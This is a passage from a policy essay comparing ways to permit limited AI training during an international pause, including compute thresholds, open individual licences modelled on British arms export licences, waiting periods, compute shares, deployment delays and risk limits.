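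This argument is convincing for frontier runs. A developer who is wrongly refused loses time and can apply again, but if officials wrongly permit a run, they may have to deal with a dangerous model that several people have already copied. This difference shrinks for smaller runs, because an ordinary mistake is easier to survive. Officials also have to rely on what the applicant tells them, so a developer willing to file a false notice could file a false application too. Reviewers would catch some lies by asking questions, but they would still have to monitor the run.

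Even under the draft agreement, the technical body would approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer could make during training and would only have to report. Scher and colleagues evidently accept advance permission once an official has examined the project. The disagreement is about whether a published class could ever adequately replace that examination.

The answer depends heavily on where the pause sets its limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify compute limits and would prohibit training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of these also require licensing or monitoring from a lower level, 10²² FLOP in the draft agreement and 10²⁵ FLOP in the other two. A general authorisation for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP would cover models trained with 100 to 10,000 times the specimen ceiling. It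 would be far more useful to frontier companies, but it would fail the two most important conditions, that the risk is known and that a breach would be bearable.

### The case for no exemptions

A stricter group of critics would have frontier companies stop training altogether, at least for a time. In the first of four options that Lifland and colleagues offer, the government would order a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, perhaps by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference (running existing models). The main attraction is that inspectors would not have to tell a lawful training run from an unlawful one, so they could have stopped Harrow's run 12 on its first day.

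This is the best way to begin a pause because it needs little preparation. It is less attractive as a permanent rule because companies could not retrain a model to fix a newly discovered fault, and governments would face more pressure to make informal exceptions the longer the halt lasted. Lifland and colleagues treat it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a less absolute version, in which states would prohibit runs above a compute threshold and restrict research that weakened the threshold, while people went on using existing models. The restriction on research matters for any general authorisation because a hundred lawful small runs could together reveal a much more efficient training method, even if every resulting model were harmless. An authority could reduce this danger by excluding experiments on training methods from the general authorisation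 and asking developers to apply for them individually. This would not catch every discovery, because engineers also learn from ordinary work.

CAAT has a different objection, that open arms export licences let a government appear restrained while the trade goes on. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the British government had unlawfully licensed arms for Saudi Arabia to use in Yemen, and ordered it to stop issuing new licences. CAAT reports that exports continued under existing licences, including more than 60 open ones. It wants existing licences suspended whenever a government stops issuing new ones.

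The same could easily happen in a pause. That is another reason for any closure to apply to every new run, whoever starts it, and for governments to publish the total compute used under the authorisation.

### Designs between the two

Under the specimen class, a frontier company could train a weather model or a small text model for research. It couldn't retrain its flagship models, even to close a security hole, because their earlier training would already exceed the ceiling many times over. Retraining to fix such flaws is probably the most valuable training for a frontier company that a pause could permit, and it needs a form of permission between a general licence and approval of each run.

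| Design | What officials control | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open individual licence | Which developer may train, and within what limits | Maintaining existing frontier models | A trusted developer may change |
| Notice with a waiting period | Runs they object to before a deadline | Unusual small runs | An overworked office lets everything through |
| Compute shares | How a company divides its chips | Slowing large companies | One run may still be very large |
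| Delay before use | When a new model may help with AI research | Slowing automated research | Training itself continues |
| Risk limit | The total danger a company may create | A mature system with skilled assessors | Nobody can yet measure the risk well |

#### An open individual licence

The OIEL is the most promising model. Officials would assess one developer's security, compute controls and past conduct, then let it train within limits set for that developer, without further approval. For example, the licence might name four existing models and allow up to 10²² FLOP of repair work on each over a year, using listed methods and with inspectors on site.

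A general licence has to be safe in the hands of the most skilled developer who might use it. An individual licence avoids this weakness because it can set a lower ceiling for a company with unusually efficient methods. The Carnegie Endowment's case for regulating developers as entities also supports tailoring licences to companies, because a company's staff and procedures change more slowly than its models. *Certified Safe* would similarly let its board consider an applicant's experience when deciding how closely to supervise a project.

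Some of the OIEL's smaller rules would work well for AI training. The Export Control Joint Unit generally requires a new application if the holder wants to export different goods. At renewal, the holder must explain why it needs any destination to which it exported fewer than five times in the past year. If the company becomes a new legal entity, it must apply again. An AI authority could likewise require a new application for each added model, remove permissions the developer hadn't used, and reassess the company after a takeover.

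The British term of three to five years would be much too long, and a year seems a sensible maximum. If ten frontier developers applied each year and each assessment occupied five specialists for four months, the work would need about 17 full-time specialists, which a large government could afford.

Officials might become too friendly with companies they assessed every year, or give national favourites generous terms. Publishing each licence's limits and letting foreign observers attend the assessments would help. A developer could also pass its assessment and then cheat, so inspectors would have to check its training runs as closely as they would under a general authorisation.

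#### A waiting period

Officials could also let a run begin unless they object within, say, ten working days. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would strengthen CAISI as the main federal body for frontier safety. In comments on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that developers would have to submit models to CAISI before release, but could release them if it missed the deadline. CAISI also could not block a release. The effect of the requirement would therefore depend on the agency's staffing.

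The same would be true of training. The UK's licensing officers finish only about half of SIEL applications within 20 working days, and an AI office working at a similar pace would let many runs start before officials had read the notices. A waiting period makes sense for a small number of unusual runs, if officials can extend it and can refuse permission. For routine runs, immediate notice gives the authority the same information without delaying the run.

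#### Rules for a whole company

Lifland and colleagues' second option is to control how companies divide their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check the division, and officials would adjust it after measuring how fast capabilities were rising.

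This would slow a company considerably, but it doesn't cap the size of a single run. A company with 100,000 H100s could devote 5,000 of them to training, and at the rate used for Harrow those chips would reach the draft agreement's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Chips that stop after a set number of operations have a similar limitation. If the authority gave Harrow's 160 chips a three-month allowance, Harrow could use all 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP on one prohibited run. Weekly allowances would force it to ask for permission again before it reached the prohibited level.

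Their third option is to restrict the models that companies use to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training about nine months earlier. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers had already backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. A delay would give inspectors time to examine a model such as the one from run 12 before Harrow used it for research. It would be a useful condition of any training permission but a poor replacement for one, because someone could still steal the model during the delay.

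The fourth option, which Lifland and colleagues consider closest to ideal, is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the company could train as it liked below the limit. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11%, so the choice of number would matter a great deal. Assessors also have no record of past catastrophes against which to check their estimates.

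#### The order of introduction

A government could introduce several of these permissions in turn. During the opening halt, it would register chips and recruit inspectors. It would then approve repairs to existing models one at a time, and give open individual licences to companies whose applications had become routine. Once officials had approved enough small runs in narrow domains, it would move such runs to a general authorisation. That might happen within months for weather models, but it might never happen for training general-purpose models to carry out long tasks by themselves.
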